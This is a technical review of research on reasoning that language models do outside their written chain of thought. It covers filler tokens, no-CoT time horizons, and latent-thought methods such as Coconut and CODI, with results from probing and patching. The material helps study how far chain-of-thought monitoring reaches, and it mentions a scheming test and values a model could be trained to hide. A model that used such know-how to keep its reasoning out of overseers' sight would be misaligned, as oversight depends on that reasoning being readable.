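*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested thirteen models with a count from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with the filler.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
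| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
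| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

An asterisk marks models for which the researchers could not write the start of the reply, so the scores may cover a biased selection of answers. This matters most for Opus 4.6. The paper's margins of error for that model's arithmetic scores imply that, out of 1,000 problems, only about 80 answers counted toward the 91.7% score and about 410 toward the 61.7% score. If the counted answers were mostly to easier problems, much of the 30-point gain could disappear.

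On nested arithmetic, only models from Anthropic and Google gained much, but four of the seven open-weight models (the last seven rows) gained 3 to 7 points on multiplication. This may be because the partial products of a multiplication don't depend on one another, while a nested expression has to be worked out from the inside out.

Small models can benefit too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tried several kinds of filler on multiple-choice questions. For SmolLM, a family of small models, full stops worked best on general knowledge and line breaks on science. But more than 64 padding tokens severely harmed every model tested except one. The best kind and amount of filler differed between models, so reporting the best combination's score on the same questions used to choose it will overstate the benefit.

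Filler can also make strong models less accurate. In Greenblatt's tests, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised accuracy to 68%.

### What the dots hold

Accuracy alone doesn't show what a model computes at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of task with known intermediate values.

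| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two facts added | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of an unnamed name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A system of equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

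Solving the equations takes a chain of calculations but no recall. In the example, the chain goes from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. DeepSeek's accuracy on such chains almost doubled, a surprisingly large gain for a method that adds no layers.

Counting, dots and the alphabet helped about equally on the one-fact task, but scores were about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. Filler before the question didn't help. On the two-fact task, counting filler corrected 135 of DeepSeek's 1,500 answers but made others wrong, so the net gain was small. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

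Attention patterns showed a route from the question through the filler to the answer. Without filler, the answer's position in DeepSeek gave at most 15.8% of its attention to the question (at layer 40) and most of the rest to the instructions and worked examples. With filler, the question's share fell to 3–4%, while the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The filler positions attended to the question and to earlier filler.

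The researchers then applied the logit lens at every dot. On the two-fact task, the first number was most readable at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but their sum was not. The missing sum is not surprising, since the model was about to output a different number. The presence of both numbers is more informative, because it suggests that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

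It is easier to find a value if you know what to look for, so Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the values without knowing them:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average score across examples, to remove tokens that always rank high.
3. Add up the scores across positions and layers, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Ask a Claude model which numbers or concepts the tokens point to, without showing it the question.

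On questions the models answered correctly, this method recovered the intermediate values 82–94% of the time with the better of two Claude models. For DeepSeek's equations, the right number was among the top two in 82% of cases before Claude saw the list. On the two-fact task, Claude relied on context such as the names of elements. When the list didn't include the words, its success rate with DeepSeek fell from 82% to 36%. The values were all easy to name, and nobody had trained the models to hide them, so the method could do much worse on tasks without these advantages.

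### Transplanting the filler

To test whether the models use the information stored at the dots, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values at these filler positions with those from another question. In the one-fact task, they used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. For example, if the original question adds 93 to Mozart's age at death, 35, the replacement keys and values might come from a question about someone who died at 77. If the model takes the age from the dots, it should answer 170 instead of 128.

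With 100 dots, the donor's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might output next. It became the model's answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when the donor run was right and the receiving run wrong. The dots therefore influence the answer but usually don't determine it. At the answer's position, the model can still attend directly to the question and may look up the fact again.

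The equations gave a similar result. Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed 35% of the answers, but only 6% of the answers became the donor's, so it more often broke the calculation than redirected it.

Another test linked these effects to the readouts, using two-fact questions that differed only in the first fact. Transplanting all the filler moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens had often found the first fact moved it up 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 positions moved it up 12 places.

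Both questions in a pair add the same number, so the model would give the donor's answer whether it took the donor's fact from the dots and added its own number, or took the finished sum from them. The test of individual positions makes the second explanation less likely, since the sum was readable mainly at the end of the filler. Pairs that add different numbers would distinguish the two, as in the earlier swap that should turn 20 into 28.

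### One pass spread out, or a derivation?

Brauer and colleagues compared where intermediate values appeared inside DeepSeek when it solved equations with no filler, with 25 filler dots, and with written steps. With no filler, the values appeared at the answer's position, the early ones in lower layers and the late ones in higher layers. With dots, the values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the dots' positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

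The filler computation thus looks more like one ordinary forward pass spread over many positions than like a written derivation. We should expect this from added width. In the example, 81 depends on 102, so it has to form in a higher layer than 102, whichever dots hold the two numbers. But the comparison is visual and covers only one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the two methods use different algorithms.

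*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), a study of written arithmetic, supports the other half of the contrast. The researchers gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and examples of how to write out the steps. They trained a separate linear probe for each variable, token and layer, and tested each probe on sums that were not in its training data.

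Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe identified B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. While the model wrote, accuracy rose to 100% for B and 97.4% for A. The probe could first read B reliably just before the model wrote "5", so it wasn't just reading the digit from the text. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't need, no probe recovered it more than 44% of the time.

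The patching results were consistent with the probe results. Kudo and colleagues replaced activations one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen, replacing activations at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect on the 5 that the model later wrote, but replacing them at the model's own copy of the equation changed it. In other model families, replacing activations at the original equation had a weak effect. The final answer depended mostly on the last written steps.

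These models could always write the steps down, so they didn't need to compute them early, and the results don't show that they couldn't. The results also don't extend to questions a model can answer from memory, where the written reasoning may have little influence.

### How long a task a model can do without writing

Researchers use the 50% time horizon to measure how well models perform without written reasoning. It is the time humans need to complete tasks at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts.

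*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, puts Astra's time horizon without chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15–40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on maths alone. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes, with a confidence interval from under a minute to about an hour. Forecasts based on data up to April 2026 had models passing 7 minutes by 2028.

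The estimate for Astra is rough because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gives 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, lowers the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gives 9 minutes. It is reasonable to assume that Astra can't do four days of work without written reasoning, but the estimate depends heavily on how many such tasks are added.

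Astra's horizon also varies widely between tasks, with a median estimate of about 24 minutes on competition maths and 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% reduces the overall horizon from 19 minutes to about 1.5. Filler still helps Astra on some tasks. A count to 500 raised its score on competition maths by 12.4 points from 77.1%, but a count to 10 lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14.2 points.

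Questions that chain facts together show that the time a person needs is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Subramani asked Astra which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor for whom a capital city's airport is named. Astra was always right when the question named the city. It was right 70% of the time when the question instead described the city as the last capital downstream on the Danube, 62% when the question gave Ulm instead of naming the river, and 20% when it gave Einstein's birthplace instead of naming Ulm. Subramani thinks someone who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in less than two minutes. Each question had only 20 to 50 answers, but a model with a half-hour time horizon clearly can't do everything that takes a person two minutes.

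Astra also differs from earlier models in its architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses a looped transformer, although OpenAI's researchers say they limited the looping. Subramani suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. If so, part of Astra's lead comes from extra serial depth.

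## Feeding hidden vectors back: does the gain come from the latent thoughts?

Latent thoughts add serial depth as well as the extra computation that filler tokens provide. Small models with latent thoughts do much better on arithmetic and some logic puzzles than models trained only on questions and answers. But the models with latent thoughts are also trained on worked solutions, so the gain may not come from the thoughts.

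### Coconut: replacing written steps in stages

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, a marker switches the model to feeding its final vectors back as input, and a second marker returns it to text after a fixed number of thoughts.

Nobody knows what a correct latent thought looks like, so the model has no examples to imitate. Hao and colleagues therefore start with written solutions and remove them one step at a time. With two thoughts per written step, the training for (2 + 3) × 4 would go through these stages:

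| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 × 4 = 20 |
| 1 | Two thoughts, then 5 × 4 = 20 |
| 2 | Four thoughts |

At each stage, training scores the model only on the text that remains. The error signal flows back through the thoughts, so the model learns to produce thoughts that make later steps easier to predict, and the first two don't have to contain a 5.

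The researchers trained GPT-2 on several tasks, including school maths problems (GSM8K) and logic puzzles they created (ProsQA). A ProsQA question might be "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?", so a random guess is right half the time. To answer, the model has to find a chain such as "Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus" among about 36 statements, which is a graph search like the earlier one from R to E.

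| Training of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, learned tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut doubled the accuracy of direct answers on GSM8K and beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but the last three rows show that the two gains have different causes. On ProsQA, a model trained in the same stages but without latent thoughts scored 95.5%, so gradually removing the written steps accounts for nearly the whole gain. On GSM8K, feeding the vectors back added 10 points to what the stages and extra positions achieved.

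### CODI: learning from a written-reasoning teacher

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single training process in which one model plays two roles. As the teacher, it reads the question and learns to write out the solution. As the student, it reads the question, produces six latent thoughts and learns to give the answer. The loss has three parts:

loss = α × teacher's error + β × student's error + γ × mismatch

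mismatch = average over layers of |teacher's vector − student's vector|

The mismatch term compares the two vectors at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher's vector there can depend on all the written steps. The term pulls the student's vector towards the teacher's, but not the other way round. A small network transforms each thought before it goes back in as input.

Shen and colleagues leave out the last written step. In our example, they would give the teacher "2 + 3 = 5" but not "5 × 4 = 20". Otherwise, the teacher could copy the 20 to the colon, and the student would learn little about the calculation. When they kept the last step, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Removing the mismatch term lowered it to 24.5%.

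CODI scored 43.7%, almost matching written reasoning (44.1%) and far ahead of a model trained only on answers (19.1%). With Llama 3.2-1B, CODI scored 55.6%, written reasoning 61.6% and the answer-only model 30.9%. The importance of the mismatch term shows that the student needs supervision from written solutions. But that supervision could teach it to answer directly from the question, so it may not need its latent thoughts when it answers.

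### Does Coconut search the graph?

Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut does well on ProsQA because its thoughts explore several branches at once. They made the model switch to words after one or two thoughts and recorded the probability it gave each possible next category. In one puzzle, "lempus" was the top category after one thought, at 33%. After two thoughts, "rorpus" had 87%, even though the route to it went through "grimpus" rather than "lempus". They interpreted this as a form of breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time. The superposition theorem shows that a transformer could search this way.

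The same trained model was also more accurate when it had more latent thoughts. But with fewer, it had to write the remaining steps as text, where it often invented links or followed the wrong branch. The comparison was therefore between latent and written steps. To find out whether the model needs its latent thoughts, we have to remove them without replacing them with text.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this with their early-stopping test, on Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, an easier logic task, the models needed on average 0–4% of their thoughts to reach their final answer, so they could nearly always give the same answer with no thoughts. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of their steps.

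Their matched comparison explains why Coconut had seemed so much better than direct answering. Separately trained GPT-2 models scored 98.0% on ProsQA with Coconut and 76.0% with direct answers. A single model trained to answer in three ways (directly, after written steps, and after latent thoughts) scored 94.2% with or without latent thoughts. On the two logic tasks, latent thoughts changed a matched model's accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

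*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tested the search pattern. It repeated the readout after each number of thoughts and added up the probabilities of the categories at the corresponding depth in the graph. Coconut became more confident in categories that led to the right answer, as Hao and colleagues had found. The pause-as-thought control, which uses learned tokens instead of fed-back vectors, showed the same pattern, but ordinary GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained to write its steps did not.

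A second control kept the recurrence but changed the curriculum, drawing 30% of the training examples from other stages. In this model the pattern reversed, and the probability on the relevant categories fell with depth. The pattern therefore depended on the curriculum and did not require feeding the model's vectors back.

Two further results from the paper are evidence against a search in the latent thoughts. Copying the previous thought predicted Coconut's next one about as well as any rule the researchers fitted. A search that adds new vertices at each step should instead change the vector substantially. When the researchers patched thoughts from a clean run into a run on a different puzzle, they recovered none of the clean answer, while patching the question's tokens recovered most of it. GPT-2 may still search the graph, but if so, it seems to do this while processing the question, a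 possibility Dilgren and Wiegreffe also leave open.

### Removing the thoughts on arithmetic

Arithmetic gives a different picture. *Observable Patterns* removed all the thoughts from four kinds of GPT-2 model at test time:

| Model | Graphs | Graphs, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
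| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Removing Coconut's thoughts lowered its arithmetic accuracy by 28 points, to 7.7%, but this drop overstates what the thoughts contribute. A GPT-2 trained only on questions and answers scores much higher, at about 17%. By the end of training, Coconut had long been producing six thoughts before every answer, so removing them put it in a situation it was no longer trained for. The problem is even clearer in the Llama version of the pause-as-thought control, which fell from 26.8% to 3.9% without its learned tokens. These tokens were the same for every question, so they couldn't have contained a partial result when they entered the network.

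Removing the thoughts from the model with the altered curriculum raised its accuracy by 8 points, to 39.1%. One possible reason is that its training kept returning to stage 0, in which no thoughts follow the question and the model writes out every step. Without thoughts at test time, it may have written out its steps again. Its accuracy was close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 that always writes its steps. In Llama 3.2-1B, removing the thoughts instead lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 49.4%, both near that model's 53.3% with written reasoning.

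Patching shows that the thoughts in this altered GPT-2 model strongly influenced its answers. When the researchers took all the thoughts from a clean arithmetic run and inserted them into a run on another problem, they recovered more of the clean output than by patching anything else. Yet the model was more accurate without the thoughts, so a model can use a representation that doesn't help it.

Patching also shows that the drop in accuracy from removing the latent thoughts is a poor guide to what information they contain. Removing them from the Llama version of Coconut lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. But inserting the thoughts from one problem into a run on another recovered almost none of the first problem's answer. The same patch worked well for CODI on both GPT-2 and Llama.

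### Finding the solution in the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe asked whether the thoughts contain the steps of the expected solution on GSM8K. They applied the logit lens to each thought, kept the ten highest-scoring tokens, and searched backwards:

1. Start from the last step of a known solution, such as 30 + 40 = 70.
2. Look for its inputs, 30 and 40, among the top tokens of earlier thoughts.
3. For each of these, look for its own inputs in thoughts that come earlier still, or in the question.
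4. Count the solution as found if every step is there in a possible order.

This example comes from a problem about the time someone spends on crosswords and sudoku. The top token was 30 (10 × 3) for Coconut's second vector and 40 (5 × 8) for its fifth.

The search found a complete solution for 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, and for 65–71% of those that the other three models answered correctly. The search could match any of several valid solutions per problem and could take numbers from the question. Without numbers from the question, the rate for the other three models was 8–17%, because their latent thoughts mostly contain the results of calculations but not the numbers used to calculate them.

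With ten tokens for each of several vectors, some matches could be accidental. As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems and found at least one of the five in only 2–8% of cases. So the token lists do contain information about the particular problem, but this baseline can't show that the information comes from feeding vectors back. In *Observable Patterns*, the pause-as-thought control had correct intermediate results at its token positions more often than CODI did.

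When the model's answer was wrong, the search succeeded much less often, in 24–36% of cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the models usually solve these problems through the expected steps and are more likely to go wrong when they skip one. If so, a failed search could be a sign that the answer is unreliable.

However, part of the difference comes from the method. For a wrong answer, the search can only succeed if the correct answer is also among the top ten tokens at the answer's position, which was true in 47–56% of cases. Among those cases, the search must have succeeded at least 43% of the time. Problem length may also contribute. Longer problems are probably harder to get right, and even among correct answers, the search's success rate with Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

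A second method, which doesn't need a known solution, takes the top number in a thought, lists calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, his friend has 5 fewer, and the number 10 appears later. A thought shows 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. If the question is changed so that the friend has 6 fewer medals, the first calculation gives 16 and the second gives 18. The thought then shows 16, which supports the subtraction 22 − 5.

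With the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this method found a full chain of calculations for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. On wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 points lower. The Llama version did up to 49 points worse than the GPT-2 version. These tests show that a number in the thoughts responds to the right inputs, but showing whether the answer depends on that number requires changing the thought itself.

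### Changing the values in the thoughts

Cywinski and colleagues did this with a CODI version of Llama 3.2-1B. They used 20 templates for three-step problems. In one example, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate values are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24. Under the logit lens, the 8 appeared in the third latent vector and the 16 in the fifth.

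The researchers replaced one of these vectors with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but it dropped noticeably when they had different ones. At the other positions, neither replacement had any effect. Problems with the same intermediate values can have different inputs, since 8 can come from 3 + 5 or 2 + 6. Averaging over them blurs the original digits but keeps the sum, so the vector's effect probably doesn't come from copies of the inputs.

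They then replaced the fifth vector with an average vector for a different second value. For instance, replacing 16 with 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than it did without patching or with a random vector, but in a minority of cases. The question still implied the original answer, which the model can partly work out from the question alone.

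To reduce the influence of the question, the researchers replaced its activations with averages over 50 versions of the same template with different numbers. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Restoring the original thoughts brought back about 20% accuracy, and so did using thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values, but thoughts with different values brought back none.

This is the best evidence that any of these models computes with the values in its thoughts. It also shows that the thoughts are only part of the process, because 20% is well below 55%. All the problems had the same number of steps and came from a few templates, so the results may not apply to problems whose steps are less predictable.

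### What "graded" use means

The claim in *Observable Patterns* that models use latent thoughts to varying degrees rests on edits along the directions that affect the answer most. To find these directions, the researchers calculated how the model's error would change with a tiny change to each number in a thought. They did this for many questions and identified the smallest set of directions that covered 95% of this sensitivity. They then edited the thoughts along those directions:

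new thought = thought + (α − 1) × (part of the thought along those directions)

An α of 0 removes this part, 1 leaves it unchanged, and higher values amplify it. The control was the same edit along an equal number of random directions.

On arithmetic, removing the sensitive part lowered the accuracy of all four GPT-2 models, while removing the random directions had almost no effect. For CODI, the sensitive part averaged 36 of 768 dimensions. These results support the paper's claim that a thought's influence is concentrated in a small part of the vector.

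On graphs, removing the sensitive part did no harm, and the evidence that it influences answers comes from amplifying it. This part made up just 2.6% of the vector's length in Coconut's thoughts. Setting α to 100 made it 2.6 times as long as the whole original vector, far from anything the network would normally produce. The random directions are still a fair comparison, because they would typically make up a larger share of the vector, yet they changed fewer answers.

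"Graded" therefore covers two different findings. On arithmetic, there is an effect at normal size, and its strength varies from model to model. On graphs, an effect appears only under strong amplification.

### Chess: better play with interchangeable thoughts

Kshirsagar tested a much larger model, Qwen3-14B, on choosing chess moves, a task without a single right answer. In the training data, each move came with an explanation in five sections, beginning with king safety and checks. Kshirsagar followed Coconut's method to replace the first two sections with four latent thoughts, then rewarded the model for good legal moves. The table shows how often the model's moves were legal on 100 positions when the latent thoughts were replaced in different ways.

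| In place of the four thoughts | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The original thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of matching length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

(The 58% differs from the 61% given earlier because it comes from a second run of the same model. Kshirsagar attributes the difference to rounding.)

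The latent thoughts were also nearly identical across boards, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so they contained little board-specific information for the model to use. The Jacobian lens recovered the name of the next piece from the model's written explanations 94% of the time, but it produced mostly noise when applied to the latent thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly shapes the weights during training, and that the improvement in legal moves comes from those changes to the weights.

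The experiment doesn't establish the first part of this conclusion. The latent thoughts replaced only two of the five sections, and the model still wrote the other three before choosing its move, so it could do the necessary work in text. When Kshirsagar replaced a third section, legal moves fell to 19% and the staged training stopped. To show that latent training improved the weights, we would also need to compare this model with one that had the first two sections deleted and then received the same reinforcement learning. The results come from one training run, and the model chose the best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as it would by picking legal moves at random.

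Another model, Switch, had similar results on maths, but its developers took them as evidence that the latent thoughts matter. According to Kshirsagar, replacing the thoughts with random vectors of matching length lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and skipping them lowered it by 19. The developers tested only problems that the model had solved with its thoughts intact, so accuracy could only fall from 100%. Some of that loss may reflect problems that the model solves unreliably anyway.

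### The gains that remain

On graph tasks, the controls account for almost all of the gain. On arithmetic, how much of the gain comes from the latent thoughts depends on which control is used. The first three rows below compare Coconut with pause-as-thought, and the others compare two ways of answering within one model.

| Comparison on GSM8K | Model | Without latent thoughts | With them | Gain in points |
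|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | 24.1% | 34.1% | 10.0 |
| Coconut, *Observable Patterns* | GPT-2 | 26.4% | 35.7% | 9.3 |
| Coconut, *Observable Patterns* | Llama 3.2-1B | 26.8% | 33.2% | 6.4 |
| Coconut, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | −0.3 |
| Coconut, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Llama 3.2-1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 0.9 |
| CODI, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 5.9 |
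| CODI, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Llama 3.2-1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | −2.4 |
| CODI, Cywinski and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B | 36.7% | 41.6% | 4.9 |

The gains within one model are smaller, possibly because learning three ways of answering interferes with latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models trained to answer in all three ways scored 6 to 22 points lower with latent thoughts than models trained only for latent reasoning. Their results may therefore understate how much latent thoughts can help.

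Feeding vectors back thus seems to give Coconut a real gain of 6 to 10 points on arithmetic, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the vectors' content from that of the extra serial depth. For CODI, the evidence is a modest gain together with the patching results, which show that the intermediate values affect the answer. Cywinski and colleagues found a larger gain on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, where accuracy was 67.8% with direct answers, 83.3% with latent thoughts and 80.4% with written steps. On commonsense questions, the latent thoughts made no difference.

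Most of this evidence comes from very small models. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, Llama 3.2-1B has about a billion, and the largest model Li and colleagues tested has four billion. Hao and colleagues also tried Coconut on larger Llama models, where it beat direct answers by 5.7 points with three billion parameters but by only 1.4 points with eight billion. Neither comparison controlled for the worked solutions in the training data. Hao and colleagues suggest that extensive training on text makes it harder for a large model to switch to latent reasoning. But they also gave the larger models half as many thoughts per step as GPT-2 and much less training, so the smaller gains may not be due to size.

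## What individual latent thoughts carry

Cywinski and colleagues studied three-step problems and found the two partial results in the third and fifth latent thoughts. This suggests that the thoughts alternate between computing and storing. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites a study by Goyal and colleagues that describes CODI this way. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* points out that the evidence comes largely from single tasks. On other tasks, the thoughts often don't line up with the steps of the solution.

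### A two-hop example by hand

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan trained a small CODI model, with three layers and six latent thoughts, to update a number repeatedly. The input is a list of numbers from 1 to 49. The first is the starting state, and each later one changes it:

s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

Here "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 12, the states are

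s(1) = 7

s(2) = 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14

s(3) = 14 × 12 + 1 = 169, which leaves 19

The answer is 19, and the middle state, 14, is the intermediate value.

The middle state could be decoded from all six thoughts. The logit lens gave it an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, and linear probes identified it almost perfectly. To find where it affected the answer, Liang and Pan doubled one input and patched in activations from the original run, one position and layer at a time. In our example, doubling the 9 changes the middle state to 27 and the answer to 25, and a successful patch restores the original answer, 19. Patching the marker that starts the latent thoughts restored up to 100% of answers. Patching the first thought restored about 80% and the second about 70%, but patching any of the last four restored none.

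The last four thoughts therefore contain the middle state, but correcting it in any one of them isn't enough. The model may read it from the start marker or the first two thoughts, which still hold the wrong value when only a later thought is patched. The model reaches the start marker, where the patch succeeds, before it has fed any vector back. The middle state is already there after two layers, so an ordinary forward pass seems to perform the first hop, and the thoughts mainly keep its result available.

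The last input reaches the answer more directly. Probes couldn't recover it from the thoughts, but they could at the marker that ends them and at the answer position, where several attention heads attend directly to the input. When Liang and Pan doubled the last input, patching the thoughts never restored the answer, while patching the answer position after the second layer always did. The second hop therefore seems to happen at the answer position, after the thoughts have ended.

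### Longer lists

With three hops, the model came closer to working step by step. In most runs, s(2) was readable early in the thoughts and s(3) at the end marker, and the last input again went directly to the answer position. In some runs only s(3) was readable.

On tasks with four or more hops, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last state before the answer, and sometimes the one before it. In a five-hop task, for example, they found s(4) in the early thoughts and s(5) in the late ones, but could not find s(2) or s(3) with either the probes or the lens. This pattern held for lists with up to 31 hops. Giving the model from 1 to 20 thoughts, or up to seven layers, did not reliably let them decode more of the chain.

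The model may have merged successive updates, as with the cups, so the missing states don't prove that it skipped the early inputs. But the early inputs also matter less than they seem to. A multiplier that shares a factor with 50 always merges several states into one. In our example, a middle state of 39 would have led to the same answer as 14, because 39 × 12 + 1 = 469 also leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 50. Sometimes the earlier inputs have no effect on the answer. Any list that ends in 10 and 15 has the answer 16, because together they multiply the earlier state by 150, which is a multiple of 50.

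With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier shares a factor with the modulus, so every update is reversible and the answer depends on the whole list. Liang and Pan report that CODI's accuracy dropped sharply for prime moduli, and that even the last state before the answer could no longer be decoded from the thoughts.

The table gives their accuracies for lists of up to 32 numbers. The second column is derived from the update rule, not taken from their paper. It gives the chance that the product of the last ten numbers in a long list is a multiple of the modulus, in which case nothing before them affects the answer.

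| Modulus | Only the last ten inputs matter | CODI | Answers only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 8.7% | 5.4% | 100.0% |
| 43 (prime) | 0% | 8.6% | 5.3% | 28.7% |
| 47 (prime) | 0% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 90.9% |
| 46 | 20% | 16.7% | 5.9% | 93.6% |
| 49 | 36% | 20.0% | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| 44 | 51% | 34.2% | 18.4% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 60% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 100.0% |
| 42 | 71% | 66.4% | 35.7% | 100.0% |
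| 45 | 78% | 67.1% | 39.9% | 100.0% |
| 48 | 92% | 91.1% | 45.6% | 100.0% |

Liang and Pan describe a sharp split between prime and composite moduli, but the results look more like a gradient. CODI does better the more often the early inputs cease to matter, and so does a model trained only on answers. CODI beats that model at every modulus, so its training does help. But it seems to help mostly with lists that the model can compress, whereas written steps usually work for the others too. (The 28.7% for written steps at 43 is far out of line with the rest and may come from a failed training run.)

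The low scores also limit what we can infer about mechanism from the prime moduli. A model that gets 9% of answers right has hardly learned the task, so the missing state more likely reflects that failure than a different method.

The late states in CODI's thoughts depend on training with written solutions. They remained when Liang and Pan removed the term that pulls the student's vector towards the teacher's, but disappeared when they also stopped training the teacher. However, a chain of states can be visible without latent thoughts. In a three-layer transformer trained only on answers to the five-hop task, each running state became readable at the position of the next input, though in a five-layer version the chain was barely visible.

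### Zeroing one thought at a time

If every thought performed a necessary step, removing any one of them should make the answer wrong. Li and colleagues set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3-4B. On school maths, the flip rate (the share of answers that changed) was roughly 10–20% in several models and higher in a few cases. It was mostly below 10% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

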